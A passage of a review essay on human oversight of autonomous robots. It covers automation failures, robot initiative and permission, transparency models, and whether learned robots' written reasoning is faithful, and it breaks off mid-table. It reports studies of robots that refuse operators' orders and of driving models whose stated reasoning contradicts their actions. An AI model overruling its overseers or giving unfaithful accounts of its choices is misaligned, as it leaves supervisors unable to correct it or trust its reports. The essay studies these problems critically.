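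Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes people perform worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. It found that people with more automation performed better and had less to do while it worked, but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Most of the evidence came from laboratories, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports no such trade-off.

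Wickens and colleagues replied that the test had used the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software guiding the operators kept working, so it is not surprising that more guidance did no harm. They also objected that the test measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. Both objections are strong, but they show only that the experiment was a poor test. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex workplaces is ambiguous. Automation probably makes supervisors less attentive, but it is uncertain how much worse this makes experienced professionals at handling a failure.

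Even if attention and skill do fade, explanations may not restore them. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* acknowledges that people who rely on a system and turn their attention elsewhere may miss a problem however transparent the system is. Bainbridge doubts that operators will watch a display if they expect the computer to work, and wonders whether they will learn much from a display they can understand without thinking. For lost skill, she recommends practice, either by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. A porter who hasn't steered the cart for a year needs practice with the joystick more than a better explanation of how the cart plans routes.

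### More harm before anyone steps in

A robot that acts alone can repeat a mistake many times before anyone discovers it. A hospital porter who steers a delivery cart to the wrong door finds out on arrival. But if the cart makes six deliveries an hour by itself and nobody checks on it for five hours, an error in its map could send up to 30 deliveries to the wrong ward.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge warns that operators may see no trend until the process is out of control. For example, if one of the cart's wheels begins to stick, the motor can work harder to keep the speed constant, so the porter notices nothing until the wheel jams. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor themselves for unusual changes and fail obviously. A display of motor effort would help the porter notice the problem while the cart's speed and route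 still look normal.

Some failures happen too fast for any display to help. Bainbridge argues that if a fault can become dangerous within seconds and without warning, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. If stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should stop automatically. A cart can usually do this, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The possibility of rapid harm is therefore a good reason to understand a robot before putting it to work, rather than to have it explain itself during an emergency.

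### From steering to judging and auditing

These changes give the supervisor a different job. Steering a cart means comparing its position with where it should be and correcting the difference. Once the cart has its own goals, the supervisor has to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, and other people may have to audit its record over weeks or months.

Bainbridge points out that a computer can apply precise rules faster and to more information than a person can, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge its decisions at what she calls a "meta-level". She considers this task impossible, arguing that if the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator is in no position to know which decisions to accept.

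This conclusion is too strong when the supervisor knows something the robot does not. The cart may be much better than the porter at planning routes, but the porter may have heard that ward 6 is moving its patients this morning. To use this information, the porter has to know whether the cart has taken the move into account. Lyons gives a similar example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows this, and also knows that someone has tampered with the ground sensors, can navigate the robot by hand. In both examples, the supervisor needs to know what information the robot uses.

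How much detail people need depends on their role in oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. It points out that someone on the loop needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. If the cart takes a longer route, an alarm can alert the porter without showing whether the route is a mistake. A message such as "main corridor closed" is usually enough for the porter to tell, and a porter who knows that the corridor has reopened can correct the cart.

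*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between people who correct individual outputs in real time, developers who look for patterns and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. At the hospital, a porter might redirect one trip, and an engineer might compare a month of trips to find out why the cart keeps serving one ward late. The porter needs a short reason immediately, while the engineer can wait but needs complete records and error rates for different conditions. Greater autonomy may therefore add more to what engineers need to know than to what porters need to know.

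### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much a supervisor can gain from knowing when a robot is unreliable. The hospital cart decides which ward to serve next. Conditions are normal for 80 percent of its decisions, and it then chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. Conditions are abnormal for the other 20 percent, for example because a ward has moved, and the cart is then right only 40 percent of the time. A porter who decides instead is right 70 percent of the time in both conditions. In 200 decisions, the average results are:

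| | Normal conditions | Abnormal conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct if the porter accepts every decision | 144 | 16 | 160 (80%) |
| Correct if the porter makes every decision | 112 | 28 | 140 (70%) |
| Correct if the porter overrides the cart only in abnormal conditions | 144 | 28 | 172 (86%) |

Knowing the condition raises the share of correct decisions from 80 to 86 percent. This prevents an average of 0.6 errors a day if the cart makes 10 decisions a day, and 12 if it makes 200. The knowledge helps equally with each decision, but the porter can use it more often when the cart makes more decisions. In this sense, the need to understand a robot can grow with its autonomy.

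The benefit disappears if the cart is right 75 percent of the time in abnormal conditions. The cart is then less accurate than usual but still more accurate than the porter, so the porter should accept every decision, which gives 87 percent correct. Knowing whether conditions are abnormal doesn't help, because no override would improve the result. It also doesn't help if the porter has no way to override the cart.

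Suppose the cart's original accuracy applies, but the porter has time to check only 50 of the 200 decisions. If the porter picks them at random, about 10 will be from abnormal conditions, and overriding those prevents three errors. If the cart flags its 40 abnormal cases, the porter can check them all and prevent all 12. As the cart makes more decisions, one person can check a smaller share of them, so knowing which ones to check matters more.

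Lyons suggests a warning of this kind for a search-and-rescue robot whose sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains. The operator could then send another robot or a human search party, or let the robot continue and expect less of it. But the robot has to recognise the conditions in which it performs badly, which may be hard when they are new to it. If the cart recognised only 20 of its 40 abnormal cases, checking those would prevent six errors. The porter could use the remaining 30 checks on other decisions chosen at random, which would prevent about one more error.

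The porter also has to avoid overriding good decisions. In normal conditions, each override reduces the chance of a correct choice from 90 to 70 percent. A porter who overrides all 40 abnormal decisions loses the whole benefit by also overriding 60 normal ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of people who take advice from AI. In the model, people decide more accurately when they are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Accepting more advice overall also helps when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can hurt when it is less accurate. An explanation that makes the porter suspicious of every decision could therefore be worse than no explanation.

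In this example, the porter doesn't need to know how the cart ranks the wards. A notice by the lift saying that ward 6 has moved could be as useful as a message from the cart, provided the porter also knows that the cart's map is out of date. More detailed insight could prevent more errors. The cart makes 40 errors in 200 decisions, 16 of them in normal conditions. If the porter could identify and override every wrong decision, and was right 70 percent of the time in those cases too, this would prevent 28 errors instead of 12. Assuming 70 percent is generous, because decisions that are hard for the cart may also be hard for the porter.

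### What the benefit depends on

The calculation can be written as a formula:

errors prevented = abnormal decisions the porter identifies and can override × (porter's accuracy − cart's accuracy in those conditions)

With the original numbers, this is 40 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 12. If the difference in accuracy is zero or negative, the porter should leave the cart alone. The formula holds only if the porter makes no unnecessary overrides and all errors are equally serious. If a wrong choice in abnormal conditions could leave an emergency ward without blood, preventing even one error might justify a great deal of transparency.

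Information from the robot adds to the benefit only if it arrives in time and the porter would otherwise have missed some of the abnormal cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers can reliably reduce risks only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation and the available actions, are able to carry out the right action, and want to reduce the risk. Transparency mainly helps with knowledge. It does not help if the stop button is broken, and it does not necessarily help someone whose mind wanders during a shift spent watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, an example the paper gives for the ability to act. The paper also notes that the overseer's knowledge has to be sufficient for the purpose, not perfect.

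More autonomy can raise or lower the benefit of understanding a robot. A cart that makes more decisions, or works in less familiar places, will probably face more abnormal cases. But engineers may give it more freedom because they have improved its performance in those cases. If it becomes right in 60 percent of them, knowing whether conditions are abnormal prevents only four errors in 200 decisions.

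Fading skill reduces the benefit too. Suppose the porter rarely chooses errands any more and is now right only 55 percent of the time. Even if the porter knows the conditions perfectly, overriding the cart prevents six errors instead of 12. The hospital could prevent the other six by letting the porter practise choosing errands, but not by making the cart more transparent about its conditions.

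## What changes when a robot acts on its own initiative?

A porter can override a hospital cart's decision only if they know the cart is making one. A porter who sends the cart on every trip knows when it will choose a route, but if the cart sets off by itself, the porter may first hear of the decision from a ward that has received saline it didn't want. The porter therefore has to know when the cart will act as well as how it will choose.

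A robot's initiative does not depend on its autonomy. A hospital cart that drives itself may still wait for orders, while a cart that moves only when a porter steers it with a joystick could interrupt the porter to propose a trip to ward 6.

*Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) points out that initiative can cover anything from controlling the robot's movements to setting the goals of the task. For example, a search robot might be free to steer around an obstacle but not to abandon one area and search another. An operator who knows only that the robot "can take over" doesn't know whether it may change just its path or also the area it searches.

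### From waiting to acting unasked

The table shows four ways a cart could respond when ward 6 runs low on saline, and what the porter has to know in each case.

| What the cart does | What triggers it | What the cart may do | How the porter can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a command | The porter's order | Only what the order covers | Give no order, or cancel it |
| Proposes a trip | The stock level at which it interrupts | Nothing until the porter agrees | Say no, and know whether silence counts as yes |
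| Goes, then reports | The stock level at which it leaves | The errands it may start without approval | Call it back while the trip is still reversible |
| Goes without asking or reporting | The same, but the porter has to know it in advance | The same, but the porter has to know it in advance | Forbid such trips beforehand, or stop the cart on meeting it |

When a cart waits for the porter's command, the porter already knows what made it act. A cart that acts without asking or reporting demands the most from the porter, because nothing prompts the porter to wonder what it is doing.

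Refusing help also takes more effort as the robot takes more initiative. *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar series of behaviours designed for a household robot called Kurt. When its user comes home with groceries, Kurt can wait by the table, remark on the groceries, offer to put them away, or announce that it will put them away and start. A user who doesn't want help can ignore Kurt if it waits or makes a remark, but has to decline an offer, and has to call out to stop Kurt once it has started.

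Some kinds of robot initiative are harder to predict than others. *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (2016) compares a robot that helps on command, one that helps when it detects that a person needs help, and one that helps whenever it can. A person can predict what the last robot will do by looking at the table they share. To predict when the robot that responds to need will help, they have to know what it treats as a sign of trouble, such as a long pause.

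People may not recognise that a robot is making a proposal, and if they don't realise it is steering their choice, they have no reason to refuse. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), an experiment with 30 participants, a robot's movements alone led people to choose in line with what it intended to do.

### When either side can take control

In mixed-initiative control, the person and the robot can each take control or hand it over during a task. Jiang and Odom describe a robot that repeatedly estimates the state of the task and what its operator is doing. It then follows the operator's command, seizes control or gives it up. One reason to let the robot switch is that, according to earlier work they cite, operators rarely change the level of autonomy even when doing so would improve performance.

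Engineers disagree about who should have the final say. Jiang and Odom cite the principle that only the human may decide when automation changes, and contrast it with an argument by Moray and colleagues that the machine must have final authority when time is short. The hospital could combine the two by letting the cart brake for a patient without permission, but not letting it overrule the porter about which ward comes first. The porter would have to know which decisions the cart can make on its own.

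*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to a robot that can take the initiative. Twenty people each guided a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back five times. They could drive it with a joypad, or click on a map and let it drive itself. For ten of them, only the operator could switch between these modes, while for the other ten, the robot could switch too.

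In every trial, the researchers distracted the operator for 30 seconds with a puzzle about rotated shapes. For another 30 seconds, they added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made it worse at driving itself. The robot decided whether to switch by comparing its actual speed with the speed an ideal planner would expect. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen announced every switch.

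The robot drove itself for about 80 percent of the time in the first group and 77 percent in the second. The groups therefore differed in who could take the initiative, but hardly in how much of the driving the robot did. After each trial, participants rated their trust in the robot and how well they and the robot had perceived each other's intentions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | First trial | Last trial |
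|---|---|---|
| Trust, only the operator can switch | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Trust, either can switch | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Shared understanding, only the operator can switch | 4.25 | 4.70 |
| Shared understanding, either can switch | 4.15 | 4.80 |

Only the increases in the mixed-initiative group were statistically significant. But shared understanding rose by 0.45 points in one group and 0.65 in the other, a small difference with ten people in each, and the groups' averages over all five trials did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that people can get used to a robot that takes control from them, but not that the robot's initiative changed how well they understood it.

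Within the mixed-initiative group, people who reported better shared understanding tended to finish faster (a correlation of −0.72 with completion time) and to switch modes themselves less often (−0.66). Understanding the robot may have helped them, but people who did well may also have concluded that they had understood it. Nobody tested whether they could predict the robot's next mode switch.

Chiou and colleagues did not vary transparency, and they gave everyone 20 to 25 minutes of training, which included the basics of how the system worked. That knowledge could matter because a program that monitors speed may not distinguish an operator who slows down to inspect some rubble from one who is distracted. The alarm signals that the operator has lost control, but only operators who know what triggers that loss can anticipate it.

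### A robot that refuses orders

*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) went further and let a robot disobey. Ten students each led an imaginary mission on another planet. They had four minutes to find boxes in a room and solve the multiplication problems inside, which stood for measuring rocks. Meanwhile, a simulated robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results before time ran out. Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could also act on its own.

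The second robot chose between goals with a simple formula:

priority = importance × urgency

Importance was a goal's expected benefit minus its costs, which the researchers held constant. Obeying commands stayed equally urgent throughout a run, while finding a signal and transmitting became more urgent with time. After 150 seconds, the robot looked for a signal if it did not have one. After 195 seconds, it started the transmission. The robot could refuse an order from the student that conflicted with these actions.

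The students transmitted their data in an average of 2.6 of the three runs with the robot that took initiative, compared with 0.8 with the obedient one. They also gave it fewer commands, 54 instead of 80. They solved no more problems, and although they got more of them right, the difference was not significant. On a nine-point scale, they rated the robot that took initiative as more of a team member (7.0 against 3.5).

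Nine of the ten students gave an order that the robot refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot (4.6 versus 4.7). Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people overlook disobedience when it helps the team. However, a robot that never refused an order also scored near the middle of the scale, so the question may not have measured perceived disobedience well.

The students were happy with a robot that overruled them, even though nobody had shown them its formula. But the robot announced each change of goal and gave a reason whenever it refused, for example that it could not stop because it was looking for a transmission location. Schermerhorn and Scheutz added these messages to make the disobedience acceptable and never tested the robot without them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would accept a robot that refuses without explanation, so it isn't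 clear evidence against the claim that people need to understand an autonomous robot.

It does suggest that a short reason can be enough when the person already knows and shares the robot's goal. The robot's initiative was also always helpful. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to study "incompetent autonomy" next, in which the robot's actions harm the mission. A supervisor has the most to gain from understanding the robot in that situation, and a willingness to accept its decisions could make things worse.

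### Goals instead of methods

People who give a robot a goal may still be surprised by how it gets there. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied this with 82 people, mostly university students, in a virtual military mission. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to where a helicopter would drop supplies, and along the way counted barrels that might be bombs. The robot had to find the fastest safe route.

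In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. The researchers told participants to keep strictly to this route because the team had coordinated it with the pilot. In the real mission, the robot turned off early and headed for the riverbed. It explained to half the participants that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster route, but said nothing to the others. At the end, half of each group learned that they had arrived two minutes early, while the rest learned that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed.

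Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Just after the turn, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one, whose rating had dropped. It was still 0.8 points ahead at the end. Success or failure made a difference of 1.6 points, and the explanation did not significantly change this difference. Participants who heard the explanation reported no more workload and counted barrels just as well. The explaining robot also gave spoken updates throughout, but these made no difference to trust during training, so its voice alone probably doesn't account for the result.

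The explanation preserved trust without calibrating it. In the missions that failed, the explanation was partly false because the riverbed had not fully dried. Participants could not see the river when the robot turned, so they could not tell the good decision from the bad one, and the same explanation reassured them in both cases. A porter who reads "lift B is faster" is in a similar position unless they can check whether lift B is working.

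The participants could not refuse either, because they had to stay close to the robot. Kox and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask permission before doing something unplanned, or that people should agree beforehand on the conditions under which it may act alone.

### Asking permission and explaining

*Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) reports an experiment in which a robot's asking permission had a much clearer effect than its explaining itself. Twenty people sat solving puzzles inside a line of red tape that they had been told no robot should cross. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, needed to come closer to scan their work. It either asked whether it could cross the line or crossed without asking, and either explained why or did not. Every participant experienced all four combinations.

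People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked than when it acted on its own initiative. The explanation had no significant effect on trust, and it did not help significantly more when the robot acted on its own initiative. Kim and Hinds had found that an explanation made more difference to blame when a robot was more autonomous. The same pattern did not appear for trust in this experiment, but with 20 participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

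The timing of the explanations may also have weakened them. When Pepper crossed the comfort line without asking, it explained itself only afterwards, and one participant said the explanation was no comfort by then. In the virtual mission, the robot gave its reason as it turned, well before the team reached the river. A person who hears "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" also learns what the robot is about to do, and some of Welzel's participants gave this as a reason for feeling comfortable. Welzel and colleagues would have needed a robot that announced its move and then made it without waiting for permission to separate the value of advance notice from the value of control.

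*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) also suggests that user control matters. The study tested four of the eight possible combinations of transparency, user control and proactivity in a coaching robot. Trust was highest (4.81) when the robot had all three and lowest (3.96) when it was only proactive. On average, user control raised trust by about 0.6 points, transparency by 0.2 and proactivity by 0.1. Because the study tested only four combinations, the effect of transparency can't be separated from any extra effect of combining control with proactivity. The study was also about privacy, so its result for transparency may not apply to explanations of a robot's decisions.

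The level of initiative at which trust peaks is harder to identify. Kraus and colleagues had 163 people watch interactive videos of Kurt and choose the user's replies. Some saw a robot that behaved the same way throughout, while others saw an adaptive version that left an unfinished newspaper alone, offered to put the groceries away, and threw out an empty bottle without asking. After subtracting people's general tendency to trust machines, trust was highest in the adaptive robot (0.43) and lowest in the one that always acted without asking (−0.22). The three other versions scored between 0.11 and 0.15.

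The overall effect was significant, but no two versions of the robot differed significantly from each other. The top of the ranking also depends on subtracting people's general trust in machines from the scores. The adaptive group happened to have the lowest general trust, and without the subtraction, the robot that always made an offer comes first, with 5.37 against 5.26. The robot that always went ahead comes last either way. In the newspaper scene, 65 percent of people asked the waiting robot to tidy up, but only 20 percent went along with the robot that started tidying unasked. People may want a robot's help but reject it if the robot starts without asking.

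Merely believing that a robot is autonomous seems to matter less. In 2025, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, told 16 people that a Pepper robot was acting independently and 17 that a human was controlling it. An experimenter controlled it for both groups. The robot asked participants to show an ID, help feed a cat, play Sudoku and dance. The two groups complied at similar rates. Those who thought the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere, but not as significantly more reliable, capable or ethical. The robot took the same initiative with both groups, so the study tested the effect of what people were told, not the effect of a robot doing more unasked.

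Trust is also a poor guide to whether initiative helps. Edgar, McWilliams and Scheutz (2023) found that teams performed better with a proactive robot than with a reactive one when people were under high mental load. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people worked with a humanoid robot in an escape room. They interacted more with a robot that spoke up by itself, but succeeded only 71 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent with a robot that waited. These percentages match 10 and 13 out of 14, so the difference may be due to chance.

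People also differ in how much initiative they want a robot to take. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that 67 percent of its 18 participants preferred unasked help on a demanding memory task, although working with the robot took longer. It notes that in an earlier study with an easier task, most people wanted to decide when the robot should step in. *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a video study with over 100 participants, found a similar divide between people who value speed and people who put control first. It concludes that explanations improve trust but that a robot may often still have to confirm an action before carrying it out.

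Asking a person to confirm each action becomes impractical when a robot acts often. A hospital porter who has to approve 200 trips a day by a robotic cart may start pressing "yes" without reading. Deciding in advance which trips need approval avoids this. The hospital could let the cart restock saline unasked, for instance, but require it to ask before it moves blood or enters a ward at night. The porter would then know what the cart may start by itself and when to expect a question.

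## What must a robot reveal, and can a learned robot reveal it?

A porter who knows which trips a hospital cart is allowed to start by itself still needs to know what the cart is doing on each trip and why. Lyons, and later Chen and colleagues, listed what a robot should convey to the people who work with it. They assumed that the robot's software contains this information in a form people can read, which may not be true of a robot that runs on a learned policy.

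### Two lists of what to convey

Lyons divides what a robot should convey about itself into four "models", meaning bodies of information that its users need:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad principles by which it deals with people. If it can override an order, users should know beforehand that this may happen, and when and why.
- The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its abilities under present conditions and any mistakes it has detected.
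- The analytical model covers how the robot gets from data to decisions.
- The environment model covers what the robot has registered about terrain, weather, dangers and time limits.

Two further models concern the people. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how autonomously the robot is currently working. The human state model covers what the robot has inferred about a person's workload, emotions or fatigue. For example, a robot that offers to take over driving could show that it has classified its operator as overloaded, so that the operator can correct the robot if it is wrong.

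Some of this information doesn't have to appear on a screen. Lyons suggests using training to teach people the robot's purpose and the principles of its analysis. The robot's current goal changes too often to be taught this way.

In 2014, Chen and colleagues published the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which is based on the situation awareness of the person receiving the information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes its three levels. At level 1, the robot conveys its current state, goals and plans, which helps people perceive what it is doing. At level 2, it conveys its reasoning and the constraints it considers, which helps them understand why. At level 3, it conveys its predictions, how uncertain they are and how likely it is to succeed, which helps them anticipate what comes next.

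The paper applies the levels to a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The simplest display showed facts such as the mule's location, resources and goal. Fuller versions added the main motive behind its plan, such as saving time, then its predicted arrival and use of resources, and finally markings for uncertain information. People understood the mule's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at motives. Marking uncertain information didn't improve the results further. Perhaps a motive such as saving time means more to someone who can also see the arrival time. But each display contained everything in the simpler ones, so the experiment can't show what predictions would achieve without motives.

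### One search robot at two levels of autonomy

Suppose a tracked robot searches a collapsed building for survivors. At low autonomy, an operator steers it using its camera, and it does nothing by itself except stop for obstacles. At high autonomy, it chooses which rooms to search, judges whether a heat reading comes from a person, and decides when to move on. The table lists an item as necessary if the operator would probably decide worse without it and could not easily get it elsewhere.

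| Information | The operator steers | The robot runs the search |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and principles (intentional model) | A short briefing is enough | Necessary, including whether the robot may ignore a recall while it checks on a survivor |
| Goal and progress (task model, SAT level 1) | The operator already has it | Necessary: where it is heading and which rooms it has finished |
| Condition and surroundings (environment model, SAT level 1) | Necessary in detail, because the operator has to steer | Necessary in outline, such as blocked rooms and heavy smoke |
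| Reasons (analytical model, SAT level 2) | Necessary only for unexpected stops | Necessary: what it treats as a sign of a person and why it skipped a room |
| Predictions and uncertainty (SAT level 3) | Necessary for battery and radio range | Necessary also for when it will finish and how likely it is to have missed someone |
| Division of work (teamwork model) | Obvious | Necessary: who checks doubtful heat readings |
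| The operator's condition (human state model) | Unnecessary | Necessary only if the robot changes its behaviour in response |

The operator needs to know more about a highly autonomous robot, but what they need to know depends on which decisions the robot takes over. If it chose only its path between rooms, the operator would not need to know how it classifies heat. The operator also doesn't need some details, such as the position of every piece of rubble.

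The operator most needs to know the robot's reasons and uncertainty when it reports a room as empty. To decide whether to send it back, the operator needs to know that it looks for body heat and may miss a person lying under cold concrete. A message such as "search complete" shows progress but gives the operator no reason to doubt the result.

### Displaying a plan while it runs

A robot with an explicit plan can supply much of this information directly. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, define transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making. By their definition, users should be able to ask at any time for the robot's abilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, and for reports of unexpected events. They contrast this with a robot that explains itself only when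 it detects its own abnormal behavior, which it may fail to do.

The same researchers built R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes its plan as six "drives", or possible goals. Each drive has a priority and a condition that activates it, and an urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. From highest to lowest priority, the drives are to sleep, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid a collision and roam. The priority of sleep, however, starts very low and rises over time. The robot sleeps only near an obstacle so that nobody trips over it.

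The robot's planning software sends a message to a computer whenever part of the plan starts, succeeds, fails or reads a sensor, and a program called ABOD3 highlights that part on a diagram. The display is reliable because its messages come from the software that selects the robot's actions, so when the "Detect Human" box lights up, the robot is running that part of its plan.

A complete display would overwhelm most people because this type of plan can activate its elements thousands of times a minute. Theodorou and colleagues recommend an overview for ordinary users and more detail for developers. In their experiments, they mostly displayed only the six drives.

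In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of R5, and about half of them saw the diagram beside it. In the other, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre, with the diagram switched on for some and off for others. Nobody explained the diagram. Wortham and colleagues then asked questions such as what the robot was trying to do and why its lights flashed, and scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6. The average score for the video was 1.86 without the diagram and 3.39 with it, compared with 1.89 and 3.52 for the live robot.

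These are large improvements, although people with the diagram still earned little more than half the points. Some with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among those who watched the video, accuracy nearly doubled with the diagram, but the share who said they understood the robot's objective rose only from 68 to 74 percent.

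The scoring has some weaknesses. One researcher marked all the answers, though without knowing who had seen the diagram. The paper gives both results out of six, but it also reports counting an extra question in the live experiment, which should have raised that experiment's maximum to eight. People had to explain what they had seen, and some answers were close to the labels on the diagram. Predicting the robot's next action would have been a harder test.

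Labels can also mislead. The "Detect Human" drive responds to heat, so an animal could set it off. Someone reading the label would know which drive was active but might think the robot could recognise people. To correct that impression, the display would have to show what the sensor measures and how often it is wrong.

### Adding transparency automatically

Building such displays takes work, and few developers do it thoroughly. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) proposes separating this work from programming the task. A developer writes the robot's behaviour as usual and, where necessary, adds notes on what its parts mean. Someone also enters settings, such as how experienced the users are. A separate program then runs the behaviour and chooses what to convey and how. For example, if the robot's microphone picks up a lot of noise, the program can avoid using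 the speaker.

Even a simple addition such as a light can help. A robot that has finished its job looks the same as one that is waiting to continue, unless a light stays on while its program is running. The search robot's operator could use such a light to tell whether the robot had stopped for good in a doorway or was taking a measurement.

The approach works best when the program can find the reasons for an action in the robot's code. Walker points out that a scripted decision has causes in the code's logic, while a learned policy's decision may depend only on numbers that mean nothing to a user. The more a robot relies on learned policies, the less an automatic layer can reveal. It could still display the search robot's position, battery level and camera image, but it could not explain why the robot turned away from a room.

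### How a learned robot comes to write reasons

Some learned robots appear to solve this problem by writing out their reasons. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. A reasoning version first writes about the scene and its next step, then uses this text as an additional input to compute the movement.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe how they trained such a model. They started with recordings of a simulated robot arm doing household tasks. Google's Gemini model watched the videos, divided each one into steps, and wrote a sentence for each step and the time at which it ended. After checking these by hand, the researchers trained the robot's model to reproduce both the text and the movements. Its training minimised a weighted sum:

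total error = w × error in the text + (1 − w) × error in the movements

They set w to 0.5, so both errors counted equally. The model computes each movement from the image, the instruction and the text, but the formula does not measure whether the movement achieves what the text describes. If the image and instruction determine the right movement, the model can learn to move correctly while making little use of the text.

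The training data may also contain reasons that nobody acted on. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a sequence of actions a household robot has already completed and asks "what reasoning justifies that action choice". The reasoning must lead up to the action, in the form "I need to do XYZ, hence I should choose this action". A robot trained on such text learns to present reasons as if they came before the decision, even though the language model that wrote the training text already knew the decision. This doesn't prove that the robot's own reasons are an afterthought, because the trained robot writes them before it moves.

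Developers have reasons to leave out the reasoning text. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) notes that writing it can make a robot take several seconds to compute a single action, and offers lighter methods that keep most of the benefit. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses reasoning text during training and removes that part of the system before the robot is deployed. According to *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), reasoning helps a robot only if the reasoning is reliable, relevant to the action and built into the policy in a way that shapes what the policy learns. None of these benefits requires the trained robot to write anything for its supervisor.

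### Readable and faithful accounts

A robot's account of its reasons is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it describes what actually led to the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes faithfulness from usefulness, because writing such an account can improve a robot's performance even if it doesn't reflect how the robot chose the action.

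Their example is a self-driving car that meets a fallen tree. The car writes that the tree blocks its lane and the next lane is clear, so it will change lanes. If this account is faithful, the car should drive straight on without the tree there. And if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the car's text, the car should turn right, whatever the camera shows.

Such interventions are hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues measure consistency instead. They check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the car's path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They prove that a faithful account passes all five checks if the judge makes no mistakes. An account that passes may still be unfaithful, because the car could write a consistent account and compute its path in some other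 way.

Many accounts fail even these checks. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, Gemini judged only 27.7 percent of accounts fully consistent after the driving model's initial training. Further training that rewarded accurate driving raised this to 43.4 percent, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4 percent. This last increase is weak evidence that the text had more influence on the driving, because a model rewarded for consistency may just get better at writing text to suit a path it would have taken anyway.

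The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their best model wrote an appropriate response in 18.2 percent of cases and planned an appropriate path in 31.8 percent, but the two matched in only 7.6 percent. For Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model, they matched in 4.6 percent. The difference is about two scenes, so it is weak evidence of which model is better. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

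### Does the text drive the movement?

A more direct test is to interfere with the text and see what the robot does. *Fast ECoT* (2025) stops the reasoning after each step, forces the model to act, and measures how far that action is from the one it produces after the full text. A large distance indicates that the rest of the text affects the action, but not necessarily in the way a reader would expect, since nonsense could also change the action.

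Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, changed the content. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes new text before every ten movements. The test had ten tasks in the same scene, such as turning on a stove, so the camera image could not reveal which one the arm was supposed to do. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning text or both, and ran 600 trials for each combination:

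| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
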